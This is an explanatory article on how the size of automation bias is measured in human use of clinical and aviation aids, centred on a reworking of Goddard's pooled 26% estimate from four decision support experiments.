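# The size of automation bias: systematic reviews and meta-analyses

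## What automation bias is and how its size is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, so that the aid's errors become the user's. The aid may be a cockpit warning system, a prescribing alert or software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray. People usually do better with such aids than without them, because most aids are right most of the time. Published estimates of how much errors increase when the aid is wrong range from slight to enormous. Some of that spread comes from real differences between tasks and people, but much of it comes from how researchers calculate the effect. They can describe the same behaviour as a loss of 20 points, a loss of 35 points or a doubling of errors.

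Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an aid, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software warns a junior doctor against a drug that is safe for the patient, and the doctor leaves it out. That is a commission error. If the software fails to warn of a dangerous interaction between two drugs, and the doctor prescribes both because there was no alert, that is an omission error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 senior medical students in both situations, using a simulated prescribing system.

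The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research of the 1990s, when flight computers were taking over navigation, fuel planning and fault detection. In a 1998 study of pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues called the bias "recently documented" and attributed it to people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Medical researchers later applied the idea to clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians advice, alerts or interpretations about a patient.

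That definition describes a habit of mind, but most experiments observe only people's answers, and a wrong answer that matches wrong advice doesn't prove that the person skipped the check. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people made commission errors even after looking at all the information they needed to catch the mistake. A related concept is automation complacency, in which people doing several tasks stop monitoring the automated one. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), separates the two concepts but includes studies of both, because they lead to the same kinds of error and the literature often doesn't distinguish them. On this view, commission errors are the clearer sign of automation bias, because omission errors could come from either.

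### Counting the errors

Measuring automation bias requires a comparison group without the automated aid, to show how many errors people make anyway. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an early experiment in which 80 students flew a simulator, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told the aided students that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The difference is the effect of the aid.

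Skitka measured commission errors only in the students who had the aid, and they followed its wrong instruction on an average of 3.92 of six occasions. Skitka gave no figure for unaided students, reasoning that nobody can obey an aid they don't have. But people can reach the same wrong answer without an aid, so the two groups can be compared on how often they do. Lyell and colleagues found that students left out the safe drug 7.4% of the time when no alert appeared and 64.3% of the time when there was a false alert against prescribing it.

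Studies use four main measures:

- the error rate after wrong advice
- the share of wrong advice that people follow
- negative consultations, meaning cases in which a person's answer was right before seeing the advice and wrong after it
- the change in accuracy between two conditions

In an invented example, clinicians judge whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Without an automated aid, they are right 80% of the time. With the aid, they are right 95% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong.

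If 100 clinicians each get wrong advice on a yes-or-no question and 40 end up wrong, the error rate after wrong advice is 40%. The share of wrong advice followed is also 40%, because every wrong answer matches the advice. With more options the two can differ, since a doctor may reject a wrong diagnosis and settle on another wrong one. Researchers can also ask for an answer before showing the advice. If 80 of the clinicians are right at that point, accuracy falls by 20 points, from 80% to 60%. If the 20 who are wrong at first keep their answers, which match the advice, the other 20 errors are negative consultations, meaning right answers changed to wrong ones after the advice.

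If 40% of people follow wrong advice but 20% would have made the same error without the aid, the advice changed the answers of only 20%. Negative consultations therefore isolate the effect better than the share of wrong advice followed, because they leave out people who were already wrong in the same way as the aid. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) make the general point that when a person's first answer already agrees with the advice, the final answer doesn't show whether they relied on it. They use "over-reliance" only for a switch from right to wrong.

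Researchers have not agreed on how to count over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and sorted them by how they classify each combination of first answer, advice and final answer. Ten used a scheme that counts a clinician as over-relying if their first answer was wrong, the advice was wrong and they stayed wrong. Another ten used a scheme that excludes that clinician altogether. In the invented example, 40 people are over-reliant under the first scheme and 20 under the second.

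Some measures don't separate good advice from bad. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the aid, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements that end with the person adopting the aid's answer. A clinician who follows only good advice can score the same on either measure as one who follows only bad advice. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, call both measures insufficient for this reason. Across four medical studies, they found agreement of up to 81%, while the aids' influence on the quality of decisions varied widely.

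Negative consultations also have drawbacks as a measure. They require a first answer, which most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collect, but a clinician at work often sees the advice and the case together. Asking for a first answer makes people think about the case before they see the advice, which may reduce the automation bias being measured. It also rules out some omission errors, because people have to look at the case to answer. And people asked the same question twice sometimes change a right answer for no reason, so a few right-to-wrong switches would occur without any advice.

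The measured rate also depends on the denominator. Goddard had 26 general practitioners work through 20 prescribing cases each, 520 in all, with wrong advice in 30% of them. The doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases. But only 156 cases carried wrong advice, so if all the switches happened there, the rate is about 17%. The doctors' first answers were right only about half the time, so they started with a right answer in perhaps 79 of those 156 cases, and the rate among those would be roughly a third. Similarly, in the invented example, the 20 negative consultations are 20% of the clinicians given wrong advice and 25% of those who started out right.

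### Two baselines

Studies measure changes in accuracy against two baselines. The no-advice baseline is how people perform on the same cases without the aid, and the correct-advice baseline is how they perform when the aid is right. In the example, accuracy after wrong advice is 20 points below the first baseline and 35 points below the second. The 15-point difference comes from correct advice raising accuracy from 80% to 95%, not from wrong advice misleading people. Someone deciding whether to install the aid needs the 20-point figure, because the alternative is having no aid. The 35-point figure shows how much performance varies with the quality of the advice.

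Researchers express the gap between the two error rates in different ways. If people make errors in 40% of cases after wrong advice and 20% unaided, the risk difference is 20 percentage points. The risk ratio divides the first rate by the second, giving 2.0, or twice as many errors. The odds ratio divides the odds instead, which are errors per right answer. These are 40 to 60, or 0.67, after wrong advice and 20 to 80, or 0.25, unaided, so the odds ratio is 2.67.

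| Figure | Working | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate after wrong advice | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Wrong advice followed | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Negative consultations, of everyone given wrong advice | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Negative consultations, of those right at first | 20 of 80 | 25% |
| Accuracy lost, no-advice baseline | 80 − 60 | 20 points |
| Risk ratio, no-advice baseline | 40% ÷ 20% | 2.0 |
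| Odds ratio, no-advice baseline | (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) | 2.67 |
| Accuracy lost, correct-advice baseline | 95 − 60 | 35 points |
| Risk ratio, correct-advice baseline | 40% ÷ 5% | 8.0 |
| Odds ratio, correct-advice baseline | (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) | 12.67 |

The clinicians and their performance are the same in every row. A reader who takes the odds ratio of 2.67 to mean "2.67 times as many errors" overstates the effect by a third. This mistake is harmless when errors are rare, because the odds ratio is then close to the risk ratio (error rates of 2% and 1% give a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02), but errors after wrong advice are usually not rare. Risk ratios also depend on how hard the task is. A 20-point rise in the error rate gives a risk ratio of 5.0 on an easy task where unaided people err 5% of the time, but only 1.4 on a hard task where they err 50% of the time.

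The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues included all three conditions. Students missed the planted prescribing error in 49.1% of scenarios without decision support, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% when the software failed to warn them. The last rate is 28.7 percentage points higher than the rate without decision support (a risk ratio of about 1.6) and 69.5 points higher than the rate with correct alerts (a ratio of more than 9). Lyell and colleagues write that students missed "28.7% more" errors, which a reader could easily take for a relative increase. The relative increase is nearly 60%.

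Many experiments compare accuracy under wrong advice only with accuracy under correct advice. The 2026 narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Without unaided readings, we can't tell how much of this 60-point difference arose because wrong suggestions lowered accuracy and how much because correct ones raised it.

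Other studies compare overall accuracy with and without the aid, without separating right advice from wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes this approach from measuring over-reliance itself. The result depends heavily on how often the aid is wrong, even if people's susceptibility to bad advice stays the same. In the invented example, the clinicians reach 91.5% overall if the aid is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% unaided. If it is right half the time, they reach 77.5%. They break even when it is right about 57% of the time. The pattern also appears in real data from Skitka's students. Those with the aid missed far more of the silent events but still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68.

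### From single studies to a pooled figure

In a systematic review, reviewers set a question, search databases with stated terms, and include or exclude each study by stated rules, so that somebody else could repeat the search. A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies into one estimate. Many systematic reviews don't include a meta-analysis because the studies measured things too different to average. Goddard's thesis contains both. The database search produced 13,821 records, screening of titles and abstracts left 467, and the review included 74 studies. Only four were similar enough in method and outcome for Goddard to average. The often-quoted figure that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% comes from those four studies.

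Before averaging results, the analyst puts them all on one scale. Studies that count errors can supply risk ratios or odds ratios, which analysts average as logarithms so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. For studies that report scores, analysts often use Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in units of their standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The same loss can also look different because g depends on how much individual scores vary. A 20-point drop is a g of about 0.8 if individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, but about 2 if the standard deviation is 10 points.

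The average is weighted by precision. Say the drop from 80% to 60% comes from an experiment with 40 people in each group. The standard error of that 20-point loss, which is its typical sampling error, is 10 points. A second experiment with about 140 people per group finds a drop from 80% to 75%, a 5-point loss with a standard error of 5 points. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the standard error, so the larger study counts four times as much as the smaller one, and the average loss is 8 points.

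That calculation is a fixed-effect model. It assumes that both experiments measured the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, compare this to several people measuring the height of the same wall. A random-effects model instead assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, and it estimates the average of those effects. The true effect surely does differ between radiologists reading mammograms and students given drug alerts. Brini and Leung recommend the random-effects model for nearly all medical pooling.

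The random-effects model also estimates tau-squared, the variance of the true effects between studies, and adds it to each study's sampling variance before calculating the weights. For the two experiments above, the most common formula gives a tau-squared of 50. This raises the variances from 100 and 25 to 150 and 75, so the larger study now counts only twice as much as the smaller. The average loss rises from 8 points to 10, and its standard error from about 4.5 points to 7. Random-effects models thus give small studies more relative weight, which is a concern when small studies report bigger effects, a pattern that tests for publication bias are used to detect. Brini and Leung add that the common formula, named after DerSimonian and Laird, tends to underestimate tau-squared when there are fewer than ten studies, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. They prefer the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman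 method, which gives wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

Heterogeneity is the variation in true effects between studies. The easiest measure of it to interpret is the square root of tau-squared, which is a standard deviation in the same units as the effect, about 7 points in the example. I-squared is the share of the observed variation that comes from true differences between studies rather than from chance, here 44%. It doesn't measure how much the effects vary, although people often read it that way. If both experiments had ten times as many participants and got the same results, I-squared would rise to 94%, but the two losses would still be 20 points and 5. An I-squared of 90% can occur when the effects are all large or when they point in opposite directions.

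The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would be expected to fall. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about the average effect. Brini and Leung give the example of a drug whose pooled odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 1.8, which looks like a dependable benefit. Its prediction interval is 0.7 to 3.1, which means that in some settings the drug may do nothing or do harm. For automation bias, a higher ratio means more harm rather than more benefit, but the interval is read the same way. A hospital about to install an aid is like the new study, so the average of past studies may be a poor guide to what it will see. Brini and Leung advise routinely reporting the prediction interval when there are about ten or more studies. For smaller pools, they suggest bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeated resampling.

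## The pooled estimate from clinical decision support experiments

The 26% figure became widely known through *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a journal review that later papers usually date to 2012. It is the only meta-analysis that pooled automation bias itself, so people often quote its result as the size of the whole effect. Goddard's thesis contains a longer version of the review and lists the error counts from each study, which anyone can use to check the calculation.

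### How 74 studies became four

Goddard searched five databases between September 2009 and January 2010, combining terms for automation or decision support with terms for human factors and for error. Of the 467 papers that passed the first screening, Goddard marked 119 for full reading and kept 64. Nine more came from following up citations and one from a personal contact, bringing the total to 74. About 30 of these studies came from healthcare and slightly fewer from aviation. The rest covered military work, general computer use and other fields.

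Few of these studies set out to measure the effect of wrong advice. They usually reported it as a by-product, often without stating how accurate the aid was. Some showed only that people's accuracy fell as the aid's accuracy fell. Five reported negative consultations but had no control group. Four reported how often people with the aid made the error it suggested, and how often people without the aid made the same error. Goddard pooled those four. According to Goddard, they were also similar in that all came from healthcare, scored well for quality, and used an aid that supplied text without interrupting the user.

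Goddard seems to have chosen the studies by what they measured and not by what they found, which counts in the estimate's favour. But the choice removed most of the variety among the 74 studies, and the following results didn't contribute to the 26%. Several experiments with software that marks suspicious areas on medical images found no automation bias, although the software made mistakes that people could have followed. In a 2001 study, Moberg argued that the software's false marks were easy to dismiss because they tended to fall on things that people wouldn't have picked out themselves. In a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues, the omission error rate was 55% and the commission error rate was zero.

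### The four experiments

Three of the four studies tested doctors reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. Many ECG machines print a computer's interpretation with the trace, so an experimenter can hand out the same trace with a wrong interpretation or with none.

Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 primary care doctors ten written cases, each with an ECG. Half of the doctors also received the computer's reports. They agreed more often with the original diagnosis, especially in two cases where the diagnosis was uncommon and the report mentioned it, and spent 15 seconds (a quarter) less on each ECG. But when a report was wrong, doctors who had it were more likely to make the same mistake. Goddard's pool includes 120 decisions from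 this study, which fits three cases with wrong reports for each of the 40 doctors.

Tsai and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2003 with 30 physicians, who read ECGs with or without the computer's interpretation. The experiment contributed 360 decisions to the pooled estimate, and in half of them the physician was shown a wrong interpretation.

In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave the same ECG to 105 residents (doctors in specialist training). At teaching conferences, each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a computer interpretation that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the others had no interpretation. The residents then read the ECG and chose a treatment.

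The fourth study, *A Comparison of Medication Administrations Errors Using CPOE Orders vs. Handwritten Orders* (Sowan, Gaffoor and colleagues, 2006), was about medication rather than ECGs. It tested how well staff caught mistakes in giving drugs to children by continuous infusion. In computerized physician order entry (CPOE), a doctor types a drug order into a computer instead of writing it by hand.

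| Study | Errors with wrong advice | Errors without it | Gap in points | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hillson and colleagues | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 17.1 | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.51) | 43% |
| Southern and Arnsten | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 14.7 | 1.57 (1.05 to 2.37) | 10% |
| Sowan and colleagues | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 12.5 | 1.31 (0.92 to 1.87) | 13% |
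| Tsai and colleagues | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 8.3 | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) | 34% |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 11.8 | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) | 100% |

The risk ratio for Hillson's study is 87.3% divided by 70.2%, or 1.244, and its natural logarithm is 0.218. The logarithm's sampling variance is 1/55 − 1/63 + 1/40 − 1/57, or 0.0098. The study's weight is one divided by the variance, about 102. The same steps give weights of 80 for Tsai, 30 for Sowan and 23 for Southern and Arnsten, 236 in total. The weighted average of the four logarithms is 0.234, which converts back to a risk ratio of 1.26. Its standard error is one divided by the square root of 236, or 0.065. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.234 and converting back gives the interval of 1.11 to 1.44.

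Goddard used a random-effects model, but here it gives the same answer as a fixed-effect model. Q, the standard statistic for heterogeneity, is 1.5 for these four studies. It would average 3 if they all had the same true effect, so their results differ by less than chance alone would usually produce. The estimated tau-squared is therefore zero, and I-squared is 0%.

People made the error that matched the wrong advice in 54% of decisions with that advice and 42% without it, a gap of about 12 percentage points. Weighting the four gaps by precision also gives 12 points, with an interval of 6 to 19. That is roughly one extra error for every eight or nine pieces of wrong advice. The advice therefore accounts for about 12 of every 54 errors that matched it, and the rest would have happened anyway.

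The risk ratio understates the effect in Hillson's study, which carries the most weight. Doctors in that study made the error 70% of the time without any report, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.43 even if every doctor had followed every wrong report. The share of decisions that avoided the error was 30% without a report and 13% with a wrong one. If wrong reports never prevented the error, they caused it in more than half of the decisions that would otherwise have avoided it. The equivalent share in the other three studies is between 15% and 21%. By this measure Hillson's study has by far the largest effect, although its risk ratio is one of the lower ones in the table. However, only 25 decisions in Hillson's two groups avoided the error, and chance could explain the difference from the other studies.

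### Do the four studies belong together?

Sowan's study fits the pool badly. *Impact of computerized orders for pediatric continuous drug infusions* (Sowan, Gaffoor and colleagues, 2010), a later paper on the same comparison, explains the task in more detail. Nurses had to detect mistakes in the programming of an infusion pump, using either a computerized or a handwritten order. The order contained the doctor's instructions but didn't recommend an answer or indicate that the pump was set correctly, so there was no wrong advice to follow. A nurse who overlooked a pump error made a detection error, whereas Goddard describes all four studies as measuring commission errors.

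In their 2010 paper, Sowan and colleagues found that computerized orders saved time without improving detection. They also linked the high error rate to other causes, including manual calculations and inconsistent use of the orders. A neatly printed order may have made some nurses less careful, which would be similar to automation complacency, but the comparison can't separate that effect from differences in layout or familiarity.

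Removing the Sowan study hardly changes the average ratio. The other three studies give 1.26, with an interval of 1.10 to 1.44. Removing any one of the four leaves the ratio between 1.23 and 1.30, so the average doesn't depend on a single experiment. Without Sowan, however, the pooled estimate covers only doctors reading ECGs.

The table lists 112 and 98 decisions for Southern and Arnsten's study, a total of 210, but only 105 residents took part. The two groups almost certainly had 56 and 49 residents, although Goddard's text describes these figures as numbers of wrong interpretations. They add up to 105, and the text also reports that 17 of 56 residents with the wrong interpretation and 5 of 49 without it recommended urgent revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Those fractions match the 30% and 10% that Southern and Arnsten published.

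The denominators in the pool are twice the group sizes, so Goddard probably counted each resident twice, once for reading the ECG and once for choosing the treatment. Subtracting the 17 and 5 treatment errors from the totals of 45 and 25 leaves 28 and 20 wrong readings. Southern and Arnsten report that, among residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia, 54% of those shown the wrong computer interpretation recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those not shown it. These percentages match 15 of 28 and 5 of 20, which supports the reconstruction.

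The pooled estimate counts two linked answers from one person as separate decisions. Of the 17 residents who recommended the procedure after a wrong interpretation, 15 had also misread the ECG, so each of those 15 contributes two errors. The combined ratio of 1.57 also averages two very different results. The reconstructed counts show that 50% of residents with the wrong interpretation misread the ECG, compared with 41% of those without it, a ratio of 1.2, and Southern and Arnsten found no significant effect on readings. For the treatment decision, the ratio is 3.0.

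Counting each resident once barely moves the overall estimate, because this study has a tenth of the weight or less. The pooled risk ratio becomes 1.23 with the readings alone and 1.27 with the treatment decisions alone, which also raise I-squared from 0% to 18%. The choice matters more for interpreting the estimate, because Hillson and Tsai both measured how doctors interpreted ECGs, and Southern and Arnsten concluded that studies measuring only interpretations will underestimate the harm. In their study, the computer's wrong interpretation changed residents' treatment decisions without clearly changing their reported readings.

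### How wide the interval should be

The I-squared of 0% is weak evidence that wrong advice does the same damage everywhere. Goddard picked these four studies for their similarity, so we can't infer from their agreement what happens with other aids or tasks. Four studies are also too few to measure heterogeneity. The Q-profile method, a standard way to put limits on tau-squared, gives a range from zero to about 0.18, so the data are consistent with either no variation in the true risk ratios or a lot. At the upper limit, a study one standard deviation below the average would have a true risk ratio of 0.83, and a study one standard deviation above it would have 1.92.

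The published interval of 1.11 to 1.44 assumes that the estimate of zero is correct. It uses a multiplier of 1.96, which is right when the analyst knows the standard error, but four studies give only a rough estimate of it. A more cautious method uses the t-distribution's multiplier, which is 3.18 for four studies. The Hartung-Knapp adjustment, part of the method that Brini and Leung recommend, does this and also rescales the standard error by how much the studies disagree. These studies disagree so little that the rescaling shrinks the standard error by 30%, giving an interval of 1.09 to 1.46. Many statisticians distrust that shrinkage, because a handful of studies can agree closely by luck. Using the t-multiplier without the shrinkage gives an interval of about 1.03 to 1.55. The lower end is a 3% increase in errors, which would hardly matter, and the upper end is an increase of more than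 half.

A second problem is that the calculation treats every decision as independent, although many came from the same doctors. Of the 834 pooled decisions, 690 came from only 175 doctors, tested by Hillson, Tsai, and Southern and Arnsten. A doctor who reads ECGs poorly, or who trusts computers, will tend to repeat the same kind of mistake, so a third answer from one doctor adds less information than a first answer from another.

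Goddard's counts don't show how strongly one person's answers are correlated, so any correction needs an assumption. Suppose that each person made three decisions, as in Hillson's study, and that any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.25. The variance then rises by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.25, or 1.5. Applying this factor to all four studies widens the original interval to 1.08 to 1.48. With the cautious t-based method, the interval becomes 0.98 to 1.63, which now includes 1, meaning no effect. A correlation of zero would leave the intervals unchanged.

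This correction may be too harsh for some of the studies. The 2010 paper by Sowan and colleagues used a crossover design, in which the same nurses worked with both kinds of order. Comparing each nurse's results across the two removes the differences between nurses, so an analysis that used the pairing could produce a narrower interval than the published one. Checking this would require the individual answers, which the forest plot doesn't contain.

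The wrong advice also varied little. Southern and Arnsten used one misleading interpretation of one ECG, and Hillson's figures are consistent with only three wrong reports. More doctors would have made the estimates for those traces more precise, but wouldn't have shown how doctors respond to other mistakes. Moberg's explanation for the harmless false marks suggests that it matters a great deal whether an error is easy to spot or looks right to an expert. A confidence interval calculated only from the numbers of doctors and decisions doesn't include this uncertainty.

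Goddard accurately called the meta-analysis "small" and "indicative". The effect has the same direction in all four studies, and wrong advice very plausibly misled some of the doctors. The evidence for the exact figure of 26% is much weaker. Four studies were also too few to test usefully for publication bias.

### Right answers that became wrong

The review's other measure was the rate of negative consultations. Goddard compared the four studies of it that had the most similar designs.

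Friedman and colleagues (1999) tested programs that suggest diagnoses. After using a program, clinicians dropped the correct diagnosis from their answers in 6% of cases and added it in 12%, a net gain of 6 points. Berner and colleagues (2003), who also tested diagnostic software, found 21 switches from right to wrong in 272 cases, or 8%. People were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. In Westbrook's 2005 study, the rate of switches from right to wrong was 7%, while the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%. McKibbon's 2006 study had the highest rate, 11%.

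Goddard could not pool these rates as an effect of advice because none of the studies had a control group that answered twice without an aid, so the number of switches that would have happened anyway is unknown. The aids also differed from a system that gives a recommendation. McKibbon's physicians chose their own electronic sources to answer clinical questions, and a physician could draw the wrong conclusion from a passage without the computer having given wrong advice.

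The range of 6% to 11% is lower than both the 54% error rate in the pooled experiments and the 12-point gap, mostly because its denominator is all cases, not only those with wrong advice. Few of the healthcare studies stated how often the aid was wrong, so readers usually can't convert one kind of rate into the other. In Westbrook's data, 29% of answers were right at the start and clinicians gave up right answers in 7% of all cases, so they lost about a quarter of their right answers.

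*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that shows how much these choices can affect a single result. Pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's mistake in 93 of those 120 (78%). In 81 of the 93, the unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong, so only 12 diagnoses had changed from right to wrong.

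Those 12 switches are 0.2% of all the assisted diagnoses and 10% of those in which the model was wrong. In at most 39 diagnoses, a pathologist who had been right without the model then saw a wrong prediction, so the switches are at least 31% of that group. The 0.2% reflects a model that was rarely wrong, and it would rise if the same pathologists used a worse model. The 31% comes closest to measuring how easily a wrong prediction can lead a pathologist to abandon a right answer, but it rests on very few cases.

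Researchers still compare their results with the review's range of 6% to 11%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They counted 38 negative consultations among 560 pairs of estimates, about 7%, and noted that this agrees with the review. The rate in Goddard's own experiment with general practitioners, 5.2% of all cases, falls just below the range. The agreement is less informative than it seems, because the rate depends on how often the aid was wrong, how hard the cases were and how often people change their answers anyway, and different combinations of the three can produce the same 7%.

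### How writers misquote the 26%

Later publications often give the wrong source or meaning for the 26% figure, which was pooled from four studies. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the meta-analysis to Lyell and Coiera, whose 2017 review discusses automation bias but did not pool any results. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for healthcare safety staff, credits the figure to a 2014 paper by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. That paper reports their experiment with general practitioners, which produced different numbers.

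Other summaries cite the right review but make the evidence for the estimate seem much broader than it is. Only four of the review's 74 included studies contributed to the 26% figure. A June 2026 blog post about Goddard and colleagues gives the 26% next to the total of 74, so a reader would naturally assume that all of them contributed, including the large group from aviation.

The 26% figure is the relative increase in the risk of a wrong decision when the advice is wrong. It is sometimes confused with the share of aided decisions that are wrong, but in these studies the error rate after wrong advice was 54%. Nor is it an increase of 26 percentage points, since the gap was about 12. The figure is also misleading if the condition that the advice was wrong is left out. A sentence in a later chapter of Goddard's thesis attributes the 26% increase to "the presence of automated advice", although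 the surrounding sentences make the condition clear. Without that condition, the claim would be that aids make people's decisions worse overall, and Goddard found the opposite in most of the studies reviewed.

Even when quoted accurately, the pooled estimate of 1.26 can mislead readers who apply it to any task. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, a 26% increase would have raised the rate at which students left out the safe drug from 7.4% to 9.3%, but false alerts raised it to 64.3%.

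## Systematic reviews that did not pool their results

Goddard could average only four of 74 studies because the rest had measured different things. Other reviewers had the same problem and didn't calculate an average. Their reviews cover many more tasks and people than the studies behind the 26% figure, so they are better evidence about where automation bias occurs, but they are poor evidence about its size, which some of the reviewers didn't try to measure.

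### Does the effect need several tasks at once?

Researchers long treated automation complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. In a typical complacency experiment, a person does one task by hand while an automated system handles another, and the experimenter counts how many of the system's failures the person misses. Research on automation bias used aids that recommend a decision. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both.

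On their account, people who have seen a system work reliably start to give it less attention, especially when other tasks compete for it. They look at the underlying information less often, or look at it without taking it in. As long as the automation is right, this does no harm, so they come to believe that checking is unnecessary. The errors appear only when the automation fails. This would explain why some people follow wrong advice even after looking at everything they needed to reject it. It also implies that the measured effect should be larger in experiments where the aid first fails after a long flawless run than in those where it fails early and often.

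Parasuraman and Manzey reported that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't eliminate complacency, and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. Their claims of consistency are strong, but they reviewed the experiments to build a theory and didn't estimate an average effect.

Their review tied complacency to handling several tasks at once, and many human factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) thought the same of automation bias. If they were right, a doctor reading a single ECG should be fairly safe from automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, tested this by comparing the human factors literature with the healthcare literature. They searched for papers from 1983 to 2015, found 890 and kept 40, only six of them from healthcare. They kept a study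 only if its participants made errors while using automation, and could have checked the automation and done the task by hand.

Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people who had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and it was hard to check whether the aid was right, a difficulty they call verification complexity. A pilot can check a low-fuel warning by reading a gauge, but a doctor can check a computer's ECG interpretation only by interpreting the trace, which is the job the computer was supposed to help with. Such an aid saves effort mainly for people who don't check it. On this view, mental load causes automation bias, and one difficult task can produce as much load as several easy ones.

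Comparing different studies can't establish this, because diagnosis and monitoring experiments also differ in their participants, their aids and how they count errors. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues was a more direct test, since the same medical students worked through simple, interrupted simple, and complex scenarios. When the software failed to warn them, omission errors rose by 33.3 percentage points in the simple scenarios, 24.5 in the interrupted ones and 26.7 in the complex ones. The theory predicts the reverse order. Lyell and colleagues concluded that, contrary to their expectations, neither complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias. Perhaps even the simple scenarios took enough effort to discourage checking, but the theory can't yet predict how large the effect will be.

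Other evidence better supports the idea that effort matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks, describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The extra work was in fixing the error rather than finding it, so this supports only part of Lyell and Coiera's argument.

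Lyell and Coiera called the literature fragmented. They noted that researchers report automation bias in very different ways and that few studies tested it statistically against a control condition, which made a useful average impossible.

### Two reviews of AI advice

Most of the aids in these older reviews followed rules written by their designers. *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems* (Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues, 2021) examined whether clinicians diagnose better with software that learns from past cases than without it. The review covered studies published between January 2010 and May 2019. It screened 5,154 abstracts and included 37 studies, all of which used medical images. The median study had four clinicians, each reading 123 cases.

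The 37 studies contained 107 results with a significance test. Clinicians did better with the software on 54 of these and worse on four, while the other 49 showed no clear change. Six studies took place in realistic clinical conditions, and 16 of their 20 tested results showed no difference. Vasey and colleagues concluded that there was only sparse evidence that the software improves diagnosis. They didn't do a meta-analysis because the studies covered different diseases and measured performance in different ways. They also judged 28 of the 37 to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

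None of these figures measures automation bias, because they combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. A result of "no change" could result from a large loss when the advice was wrong and an equal gain when it was right.

The detailed results show a possible sign of commission errors. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that clinicians identify, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that they correctly clear. Counting results that were not tested for significance, sensitivity rose with 19 of 32 systems and fell with one, while specificity rose with nine of 28 and fell with six. We would expect this pattern if clinicians accepted some of the software's false alarms, but also if the software simply made them readier to call any image abnormal.

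Two features of the studies may have kept automation bias low. In 25 of the 37, clinicians saw the software's output only after they'd had a chance to reach their own decision. In the median study, 44% of the test cases had the disease, a far higher share than in a screening programme. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites work by Heudel and colleagues in which automation bias was especially strong in ambiguous cases, when the condition was rare, and under time pressure.

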